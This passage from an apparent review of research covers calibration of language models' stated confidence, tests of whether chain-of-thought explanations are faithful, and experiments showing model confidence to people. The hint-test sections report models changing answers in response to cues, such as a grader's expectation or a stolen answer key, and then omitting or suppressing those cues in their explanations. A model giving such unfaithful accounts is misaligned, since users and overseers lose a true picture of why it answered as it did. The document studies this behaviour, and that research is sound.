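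Their remedy is to train the model on its own answers, with new confidence values attached, before reinforcement learning. Each value is halfway between the model's success rate over 50 attempts at the question and the mark for that answer, and low values appear as often as high ones. The model learns confidence from all these answers but reasoning only from the correct ones. On unfamiliar subjects, this step alone lowered the model's stated confidence and cut the ECE from 0.469 to 0.255, but it also made the confidence less informative, reducing the AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. Adding reinforcement learning afterwards gave an ECE of 0.182 and an AUROC of 0.713, both better than with reinforcement learning alone.

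*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also found that models trained this way still mostly state the same few confidence values, whether their answers are right or wrong. It proposes training a separate readout of the model's confidence instead of the written number.

### A preregistered failure and its rescue

Repeated sampling often separates right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does, but it requires running the model many times. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to train a model to state in one run the confidence indicated by agreement across ten, after preregistering the method and the criteria for success. The model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers to 1,000 trivia questions, and its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.554, where 0.5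 is chance.

Cacioli ran the model on 2,000 other questions ten times each and set a target confidence for each question, from 5% if no run was right to 95% if all ten were. Unlike sampling agreement, this method requires an answer key. The registered plan kept only the 1,107 questions where the most common answer was right, to avoid training on false answers. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the project stopped there under the registered rules. The filter had removed nearly all the low targets, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%.

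In an unregistered follow-up, Cacioli returned the other 893 questions to the training set, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same questions with shuffled targets stayed at chance, so the model had learned something about which answers were right. But it used only two confidence levels, stating 95% for 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right, and 5% for 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right. Its overall accuracy was still 7.5 points lower than before training. A linear probe on the model's activations before this training reached an AUROC of 0.837, so those activations already held more information about which answers were right than the trained model's stated confidence conveyed.

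In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues had more success with targets based on ten runs per question. They used reinforcement learning, kept questions that the model always got wrong, and adjusted the targets for how varied the wrong answers were. For Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on six question sets, the average ECE fell from 0.254 to 0.064 and the AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.673, with no loss of accuracy.

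### Correcting the numbers afterwards

The two confidence levels of Cacioli's rescued model would be easy to correct by showing "77%" instead of "95%" and "22%" instead of "5%". A developer can do this for any model by collecting answers already marked right or wrong, fitting a function that converts stated confidence to corrected confidence, and applying it to new answers. The function is usually monotone, so raising the stated confidence never lowers the corrected confidence.

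In the earlier ten-answer example, Model C was right on 100% of the answers it gave 95% confidence and 20% of those it gave 75%. Replacing each stated confidence with the matching accuracy cuts its ECE from 0.30 to 0 and its Brier score from 0.2325 to 0.08, but leaves its AUROC at 0.92. The same replacement changes Model A's confidence from 90% to 60% on every answer. Model A is then perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is still 0.5.

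AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. Applying a strictly increasing function g to them keeps every pair of answers in the same order, so AUROC does not change. If g is flat in places but never decreases, some pairs become ties, but no wrongly ordered pair becomes correctly ordered.

A correction fitted on one set of questions may also fail on another. The largest Qwen3 model was already well calibrated on MMLU-Pro, so a correction fitted there would change little and would leave the later version's confidence about 75 points too high on Humanity's Last Exam.

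A correction can improve discrimination only if it uses something besides the stated number. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the second model read the whole solution and raised the AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.50 to 0.66. But more information doesn't always help. Ma and colleagues trained a small classifier on a model's token probabilities, and its AUROC on the 2024 AIME was 0.642, worse than the 0.736 of the plain token probability.

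### Comparing an answer with its alternatives

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, obtain extra information from the model itself. They argue that a model with little information about a claim tends to accept it simply because it is in the prompt. For example, the model might report 60% confidence that a person was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confidence that the same person was born in 1990. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same kind of inconsistency in ratings of multiple-choice options.

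The method has the model generate alternative answers and rate each one separately. It then divides the confidence c₀ in the original answer by the total:

corrected confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ)

Here cⱼ is the confidence in alternative j. A small language model checks whether the alternative repeats another one or is compatible with the original answer, and the weight wⱼ is small if either is true. In the birthday example the total is 120%, so each year's confidence becomes 50%. Because the total differs between questions, this correction can change the order of answers and improve discrimination. The full method averages the result with sampling agreement and uses about ten runs per question.

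The table shows results for GPT-4.1 on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. In the first two rows, confidence is the probability of "Yes" when the researchers ask whether the answer is right.

| Measure of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| Same, divided by the total | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.220 | 0.750 |
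| Full method | 0.089 | 0.786 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.263 | 0.800 |
| Full method with written percentages | 0.161 | 0.605 |

When token probabilities were available, the comparison made confidence better calibrated and more informative, though the answer's plain token probability still ranked answers slightly better. In the last row, the model writes its percentages and alternatives as text, which is closer to what an ordinary user could do. Its ECE is still fairly low, but its AUROC is well below that of sampling agreement alone. For GPT-4.1, comparing written percentages therefore mainly lowered the model's stated confidence.

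### Asking a model to abstain

A prompt can also state a scoring rule like those in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The prompt in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers 1 point for a right answer, minus 1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering has the higher expected score when p − (1 − p) is above 0.4, which means p above 70%. The prompt also asks for a confidence value and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. After each "I don't know", the researchers asked for a best guess, which showed whether the model had been right to abstain.

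On questions about little-known subjects, GPT-5 mini answered 56.4% of the time, and 35.5% of these answers were wrong. It abstained on 63.6% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19.2% of those it would have got right, so its choices were far from random. With a plain prompt, it answered 97% of the time and was wrong in 53.3% of cases. Simply allowing models to say "I don't know" gave erratic results. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 0.2%.

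For GPT-5 mini, the full prompt was no better than accepting the same number of answers in order of stated confidence, highest first, which left 32.3% of the accepted answers wrong. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the two methods were almost equal, with 32.2% wrong using the prompt and 33.0% using the ranking. The prompt was clearly better only for Llama, with 51.5% wrong compared with 57.1% using the ranking.

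GPT-5 mini also did not seem to work out the payoffs. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, answering was worthwhile only above 99.4% confidence. But the model withheld 47.4% of its wrong answers, compared with 48.1% before. When they instead offered 40 points for "I don't know", no answer was worth giving, yet the model gave 67.7% of the answers it would have got right. Stating penalties in a benchmark's instructions, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes, may therefore do little unless developers also train models to act on them.

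## Tests of whether explanations reflect how a model reached its answer

Explanations are harder to check than stated confidence because nobody has an independent record of the model's reasoning to compare them with. The available tests are indirect and measure different properties.

An explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. It can be plausible without being faithful, and it can be a sign of a right answer without being either. Suppose a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and adds that a professor thinks it is 63. A model might copy 63 and write out Euclid's method with one wrong division. That explanation is plausible, but it is not faithful or a sign of a right answer. If the model instead wrote "63, because the professor said so", the explanation would be faithful but unconvincing, and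 the answer would still be wrong. The model might also give the correct answer, 21, after three garbled lines that convince nobody and had no part in producing the number. The shortness of that explanation would still be a sign of a right answer if the model writes three lines when it is right and three pages when it is wrong.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, count an explanation as faithful if it identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how the factors relate, even if it doesn't list every computation. They cite an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Its activations suggested that it used a kind of lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60, alongside features that calculate. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying. That explanation is unfaithful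 by the paper's definition because it leaves out the lookup.

### The hint test

In the most common test of faithfulness, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors C. If the answer changes to C, the cue probably caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the explanation mentions it. The researcher excludes answers that stay the same, because the cue may not have affected them.

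Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. According to Barez and colleagues, the test arranged the options so that the correct choice was always in the same position. The models often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong option, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The explanations never mentioned the pattern and justified whichever option the model had picked. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of cue. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

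Newer open models do better on this test. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 of them 498 questions with cues that always pointed to a wrong option. The five text-based cues changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning traces acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference.

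| Cue | Answers changed | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Acknowledged, keywords plus three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this option in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favors the option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden tags list it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

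The last column comes from a program that accepted any trace containing words linked to the cue, such as "professor", and sent the rest to three judge models. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. A trace that mentions the professor, works through the problem and ends on the professor's option passes the keyword check but may fail Claude Sonnet 4's stricter check, which would explain the 43-point gap for that cue.

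Some of the changed answers may also have been unrelated to the cue. A sixth cue, which only moved the target option to first place, changed 186 answers. If about as many of the 650 answers in the top row changed by chance, the true rate there would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. The wording of the cues also affects the rate. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure, and Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit cues. A rate from a hint test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the cue and the judge.

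Users mostly see the reply and not the trace, so they would miss most mentions of the cue. In a rougher count by keywords, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the cue, but only 28.6% of replies did. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its replies. Young interprets this gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the model to select one answer, and a reply that only names an option gives no reasons.

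Fewer usable figures exist for recent commercial models. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025 and found that 20.7% of explanations mentioned the cue. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are shares of all trials, including those in which the model ignored the cue and had nothing to disclose, so they aren't comparable with Young's figures.

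Asking a model to disclose its influences also has problems. When Mehta told the models to report any hints, they reported one in every trial that contained a hint, but also in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. Accuracy fell by 15.9 points. The rate of false reports may be inflated, because the program that counted them searched for words such as "hint" and "notice" and would therefore count "I notice no hints" as a report.

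### When an explanation leaves something out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A short text has to leave out most of what a model computes in parallel. They took explanations that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. If the answer then changed, the explanation must have contributed to the original answer. The answer changed for more than 20% of these explanations in many settings, and for up to 72% in their larger models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

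They also ran each question many times with the cue present. For a small Gemma 3 model and the professor cue, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor was close to 90%. The two small Llama models stayed below 50%, and less conspicuous cues hardly gained from repetition. Zaman and Srivastava see the rise as evidence that the model was using the cue all along and only sometimes wrote it down. But anything that happens occasionally will happen at least once in enough attempts. If each explanation mentions the professor with probability r, the chance of at least one mention in k runs is

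1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

If each explanation independently has probability r = 0.13 of mentioning the cue, the chance that at least one of k = 16 explanations mentions it is 89%. A user who reads only one explanation would still miss the cue about 87% of the time.

Their strongest evidence comes from swapping explanations. They removed the cue from the question but gave the model the explanation it had written while the cue was there, and measured the change in the probability p of the cued option:

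effect through the explanation = p(question, explanation written with the cue) − p(question, explanation written without it)

For the professor cue, this effect was distinguishable from zero in all three small models and on all three question sets, even though the explanations didn't mention the professor. So the cue changed the reasoning in the explanations, and that reasoning influenced the answer. But a user still couldn't tell from the explanations why the reasoning favored a particular option, which the researchers had picked at random.

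Barez and colleagues acknowledge that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. Their definition already lets an explanation omit minor factors, and a remark that changes the answer is not minor. They also concede that a model may need its written steps to solve hard problems, which makes the steps more likely to have produced the answer, so researchers should judge faithfulness task by task. Zaman and Srivastava are probably right that an omission doesn't make the rest of the text false, but someone deciding whether to believe C still needs to know about the professor's remark.

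### Predicting the model's answer to a changed question

Another test, which needs no planted cause, measures whether a model's explanation helps a reader predict how the model will answer a related question. The reader sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts the model's answer to the changed version, first without the explanation and then with it. If the explanation contains the criteria the model actually uses, the predictions should be more accurate with it.

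*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether GPT-4's explanations of its answers to yes-or-no questions helped 28 people predict its behavior. The explanations raised participants' average confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 1-to-5 scale, but accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.634, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Participants always made a prediction without the explanation first, so some of the extra confidence may come from seeing the same question twice.

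The gain depended on how the question had changed. When the new version added background facts, accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.82. When it reversed an assumption, for example by supposing that France had a president instead of a king, accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.40, which is still below the 0.50 expected from guessing. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also covered the new question, but they could also distract people. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would answer that police officers are in danger.

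Language models get more out of explanations than these participants did. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five models predict the answers of 18 others, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the 7,000 pairs of questions described a person, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and the second version differed in at most two details. If accuracy is a₀ without the explanation and a₁ with it, the share of errors that the explanation removes is

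(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

This came to between 11% and 37%, depending on the model. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that gave the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about the model that an outsider can't easily guess.

But in 5% to 15% of cases, all five readers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight, and explained that with equal numbers it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

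These results may not carry over well to people. Hong and Roth also used model readers, and explanations raised accuracy by about 0.15 for a stronger model reader, 0.31 for a weaker one and 0.02 for people. On the questions both answered, a model reader made the same prediction as the human participants only about 60% of the time.

Predictions are also harder when the cause is something no reader would suspect. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched for odd behavior in replies to real users' prompts and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 was explaining a script and said in 26 of 30 runs that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 runs. A faithful explanation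 of the mistake would therefore have to mention the parameter names. Karvonen and colleagues also found many behaviors in reasoning models whose cause was hard to predict even with the reasoning trace available.

### Marking the reasoning and the answer separately

Users can predict a model's next answer without knowing whether its current one is correct. Some researchers therefore grade the reasoning and the answer separately and compare the grades. Their estimates of how often a correct answer comes with flawed reasoning vary widely.

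At the high end, *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of the right answers had reasoning below the paper's quality threshold. At the low end, *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* asked four chatbots, including ChatGPT 4o, the same 110 questions about the quality of medical studies. The answer was right but the reasoning was wrong in 2.95% of cases, or about 4% of the right answers. The difference probably comes from the strength of the models and the strictness of the marking. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that the gap between right answers and right reasoning is smaller in the best and largest models.

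A model can give a right answer after bad reasoning because it may not need the reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) looked at solutions that jump to the right answer without a derivation that supports it. When the researchers made the model answer these problems without showing any working, the right answer was among its top candidates 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems where the solution had other flaws but a right answer. The model may have memorized the answers or guessed them from a narrow range of possibilities.

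How often a wrong answer comes with convincing reasoning depends on the reader. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), strong models graded solutions from 0 to 3. When both the answer and the reasoning were invalid, each grader gave full marks to at most 2.6% of solutions. When invalid reasoning led to a valid answer, Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to 16.6% of solutions, GPT-5 to 48.4% and OpenAI's o1 to 74.8%. Either the right answer made the graders more lenient, or the flaws in those solutions were subtler. Most users can't solve the problem themselves, so they have less chance than these models of noticing a flaw.

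In *ClinicRealm*, five clinicians rated models' predictions about hospital patients on a scale of 1 to 5, and scored the reasoning higher than the accuracy and safety on all four tasks. The gap was widest when models used discharge notes to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days, with 3.93 for reasoning and 2.80 for accuracy and safety.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) seems to contradict this. Across 3,033 combinations of case and model, diagnosis and reasoning scores had a rank correlation of 0.85, and the paper concludes that the models weren't just matching patterns. However, part of the correlation comes from how the reasoning was marked. Reasoning scored well only if it closely matched an expert panel's, and reasoning that leads to a different diagnosis can hardly do that, however convincing it is.

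### Signs of error in the text

An error in one reasoning step is weaker evidence of a wrong answer than it seems, since many right answers have flawed reasoning. Even reasoning that contradicts itself can accompany a right answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the long side of a right triangle as 16, then uses 13 without comment when adding up the sides, and gets the right perimeter. The contradiction shows that the written steps didn't produce the answer. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), the density of open self-corrections had no clear link with errors in either of two reasoning tasks.

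The length of a reasoning trace is more informative, because models tend to write more when they are wrong. *U-Space* (2026) reports that, on four sets of questions, the median trace for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median for right answers. *Medmarks* (2026) found the same tendency on medical questions, in models of various sizes from different developers. This is probably because models write more on hard questions and also get more of them wrong. But the lengths for right and wrong answers overlap heavily, so a long trace is weak evidence that any single answer is wrong.

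Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how well output length separates right from wrong answers in eight open models. The AUROC was between 0.757 and 0.965 on mathematics problems with open answers, which is better than most results for stated confidence, and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Length also lost more of its predictive value than most other signals when Althoubi moved from one set of mathematics problems to other question sets. A combination of six signals fitted on the first set did no better on the other sets than agreement among sampled answers alone.

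Longer texts contain more hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait", so a high count may reflect length rather than doubt. For one Qwen3 model, counting these words gave an AUROC of 0.807, which dropped to 0.474 once Althoubi removed the effect of length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* did find denser hedging in wrong answers after allowing for length, but the result was clear in only one of its two tasks.

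*Medical reasoning in LLMs* found that DeepSeek R1's longer outputs were more often wrong, and it suggests showing output length prominently to clinicians. This is possible even when a company hides the reasoning trace, because developers can often still see how many tokens it used. But the relation between length and accuracy differs between models. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek R1's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 93.3% for traces of moderate length and 44.4% for the longest tenth, while for Qwen3 an unusually long trace did not indicate failure. Clinicians would need a separate threshold for each model, and probably for each kind of question.

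## Experiments that show people a model's confidence

The confidence a model reports helps users only if they understand it and act on it, so some researchers test it on people. Usually, participants read a question and an AI's answer, with or without some sign of the AI's confidence, and then give their own answer. Accepting a wrong answer counts as over-reliance, and rejecting a right one counts as under-reliance. Researchers often choose yes-or-no questions on which the AI is right half the time, so that always agreeing with it is no better than guessing.

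Agreement with the AI is an ambiguous measure, because participants might have reached the same answer alone. A group that sees no AI answers provides a baseline. Some studies instead ask participants how likely the AI's answer is to be right, so that calibration error and AUROC can be computed for their estimates as they are for a model's.

Many of these experiments assign high or low confidence to answers at random. This isolates the effect of displaying confidence, but the displayed confidence then provides no information about which answers are wrong.

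### Hedged wording

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most of them couldn't answer from memory. The AI answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and four of the eight were right. Participants could also consult any other source. In two of the groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

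| Group | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |

People without the AI were the most accurate, and they were faster than people who saw AI answers without hedges. The group without the AI searched the internet for 92.9% of the questions, compared with 19.1% in the group that saw unhedged answers. Adding first-person hedges recovered most of the accuracy that people lost when they saw unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future.

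The hedges were random, so they can't have caused the improvement by showing participants which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, participants were about as accurate on hedged answers (75.7%) as on plain ones (73.6%). The hedges may therefore have made participants more careful with all the answers, which is a good policy when the AI is wrong half the time.

It would be a worse policy with a better AI. When the AI was wrong, a first-person hedge raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, and when it was right, the hedge lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. If a is the share of answers that are right, and these effects stay the same, random hedging helps only when

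8.4 × (1 − a) > 3.0 × a

which means a below about 74%. For the impersonal hedges, which had larger effects in both directions, the limit is about 57%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis. But models now score above 90% on many tests, and at that level a hedge is useful only if it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

The exact wording also affects how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 study, compared different opening phrases. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 92% after "I'm quite sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the published percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. Even so, the 40-point gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is a problem for any developer who wants to convert a probability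 into words.

A later experiment with the same kind of medical questions did not reproduce the gain in accuracy, though it showed confidence with numbers and colors instead of hedges. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, showed 192 people answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were correct. One group saw no confidence information. Each of the other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or a heat map that colored the less probable words red.

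The heat map made people agree with the AI more often. The single score and the diagram didn't change how often people agreed, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers, and the diagram also led people to check other sources less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The level of detail may not have caused these differences, because the heat map used token probability while the other two displays used stated confidence. Most words in a fluent answer are likely given the words before them, so a heat map may leave most of a wrong answer uncolored, and readers could take the lack of color as a sign that the answer is right.

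### What readers believe and what the model computes

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model's ordinary text conveys its internal confidence to readers. They used multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and trivia questions with GPT-4o mini. They measured internal confidence as the token probability of the chosen letter for multiple-choice questions, and as the token probability of "True" when the model judged its own answer for trivia questions. Participants saw only the question and the model's answer with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

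| Model | AUROC of internal confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers judged the answers only slightly better than chance, and their calibration error was much higher than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers.

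In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write each explanation in nine versions, combining three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. The shortest versions gave only the answer and the statement of certainty. For GPT-3.5, the other two lengths had medians of 34 and 115 words. Readers were more confident in an answer when the explanation expressed more certainty, but also when it was longer. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with the longest versions and 0.57 with the shortest. Models tend to write more when they are wrong, so longer explanations should, if anything, have made readers more doubtful.

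The certainty expressed in these explanations was unrelated to the model's internal confidence. To estimate what would happen if the two matched, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments where they did, such as those where a reader had seen "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. In this subset, readers' calibration error was lower than with the models' ordinary explanations, and their AUROC was higher for all three models. The improvement is plausible, because matched wording gives readers some of the model's information. But no participant used a system whose wording was consistently informative, and people who did might learn to rely on the wording more than these participants, who saw it vary at random.

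More accurate beliefs about the answers did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves after seeing the model's. With GPT-3.5, participants were right 51% of the time and the model was right 52% of the time. With PaLM 2, the figures were 45% and 47%. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Participants' accuracy was no higher in the subset with matched wording.

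### Labels, percentages and sources

People also disagree about what a confidence score measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who regularly used AI. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant assumed that a very confident system had already verified its answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview. Users with some of these interpretations would misunderstand even a perfectly calibrated score of 85%.

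The researchers then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Of these, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about a health question, but asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot had given.

In the main experiment, each of 5,151 people studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent speech bubble with the confidence level, icons for sources, or icons together with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. The researchers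 assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Answers arbitrarily labeled high-confidence averaged 3.77, and those labeled low-confidence averaged 3.62. Whether the answer was right made about as much difference. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, although one wrong answer multiplied force by mass to get an acceleration and another recommended watering a snake plant every day.

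The type of display made little difference, and ratings were often no different from those for the answer shown without a display. Percentages produced the lowest initial trust, although most interviewees had said they preferred them to labels. The displays also seemed to have less effect on the medical question, even though health was the topic on which survey respondents most wanted to know how uncertain a chatbot's answers were.

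The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right and asked again about their trust and overall impression. Ratings no longer differed between displays and now depended mainly on whether the answer was right. Among participants who had seen a confidence level, trust fell by 1.42 points on the five-point scale after a wrong answer and rose by 0.45 after a right one. Confidence displays may still be useful before people know the correct answer. This experiment couldn't test whether an accurate display would help then, because its confidence levels were arbitrary and participants had no decision to make.

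Trust also fell further on average when the chatbot had shown high confidence. Warren and colleagues interpret this as a penalty for confident errors and suggest that developers err on the side of low confidence. Trust may have fallen further partly because it started higher, since high confidence had improved first impressions. But understating confidence would make users waste time checking correct answers.

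### Wrong answers with no sign of doubt

Most chatbot answers come without a confidence score. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how such answers affect people's own confidence when the answers are wrong. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

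In one of the experiments, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Half of them gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no money | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI available, money | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

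People's average confidence was close to the share of questions they got right when they worked without AI, but about 66 points too high when they had AI and no money was involved. Questions that people declined to answer may have lowered average confidence in the group without AI, but they can't explain the difference. Even if everyone had reported zero confidence on those questions, average confidence on the rest would have been only about 36.

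If every answer that was neither right nor declined is counted as wrong, people who played for money lost about 38 cents each over the six questions with AI and about 8 cents without AI. The money did make people more careful. They asked for the AI's advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and got more answers right. In another experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, the share of questions people declined fell from 35% to 1% without money and from 39% to 7% with it.

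The groups with AI gave more answers but fewer right ones, so the AI's advice must have led some people to give up an answer that they would otherwise have got right. Because Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions to make the model fail, the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered five of the six questions correctly. The researchers also didn't test whether showing a low confidence score next to the wrong answer would have led more people to say "I don't know".

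### Why calibrated confidence may not improve decisions

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, 50 with 90% confidence and 50 with 60%. It gets 45 of the first group and 30 of the second right, or 75 in total. A reader who knows only the answers and their confidence scores can't tell which 20 of the 60% answers are wrong. Reversing all 50 would correct 20 mistakes and create 30 new ones, so the reader's best policy is to accept every answer, with or without the scores.

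The scores help a reader who does better than the model at one of the levels. If the reader is right 70% of the time on both groups of questions, they should accept the 90% answers and use their own judgment on the rest, which gives 45 + 35 = 80 right answers. In general, the gain over accepting everything is

gain = Σₖ wₖ × max(0, hₖ − cₖ)

Here wₖ is the share of answers at confidence level k, cₖ is the model's accuracy at that level, and hₖ is the reader's accuracy on the same questions. The gain depends on the reader's accuracy at each level, and people often struggle with the same questions as the model. A reader who is right on 85% of the first group and 55% of the second also averages 70% but gains nothing.

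With four options, a reader needs even more knowledge to improve on the model. If the model has 30% confidence in its answer, the other three options share the remaining 70%, or about 23% each. A reader who can't tell those three apart should still choose the model's answer, although it is probably wrong. This explains how participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment could get better at recognizing doubtful answers without choosing better ones.

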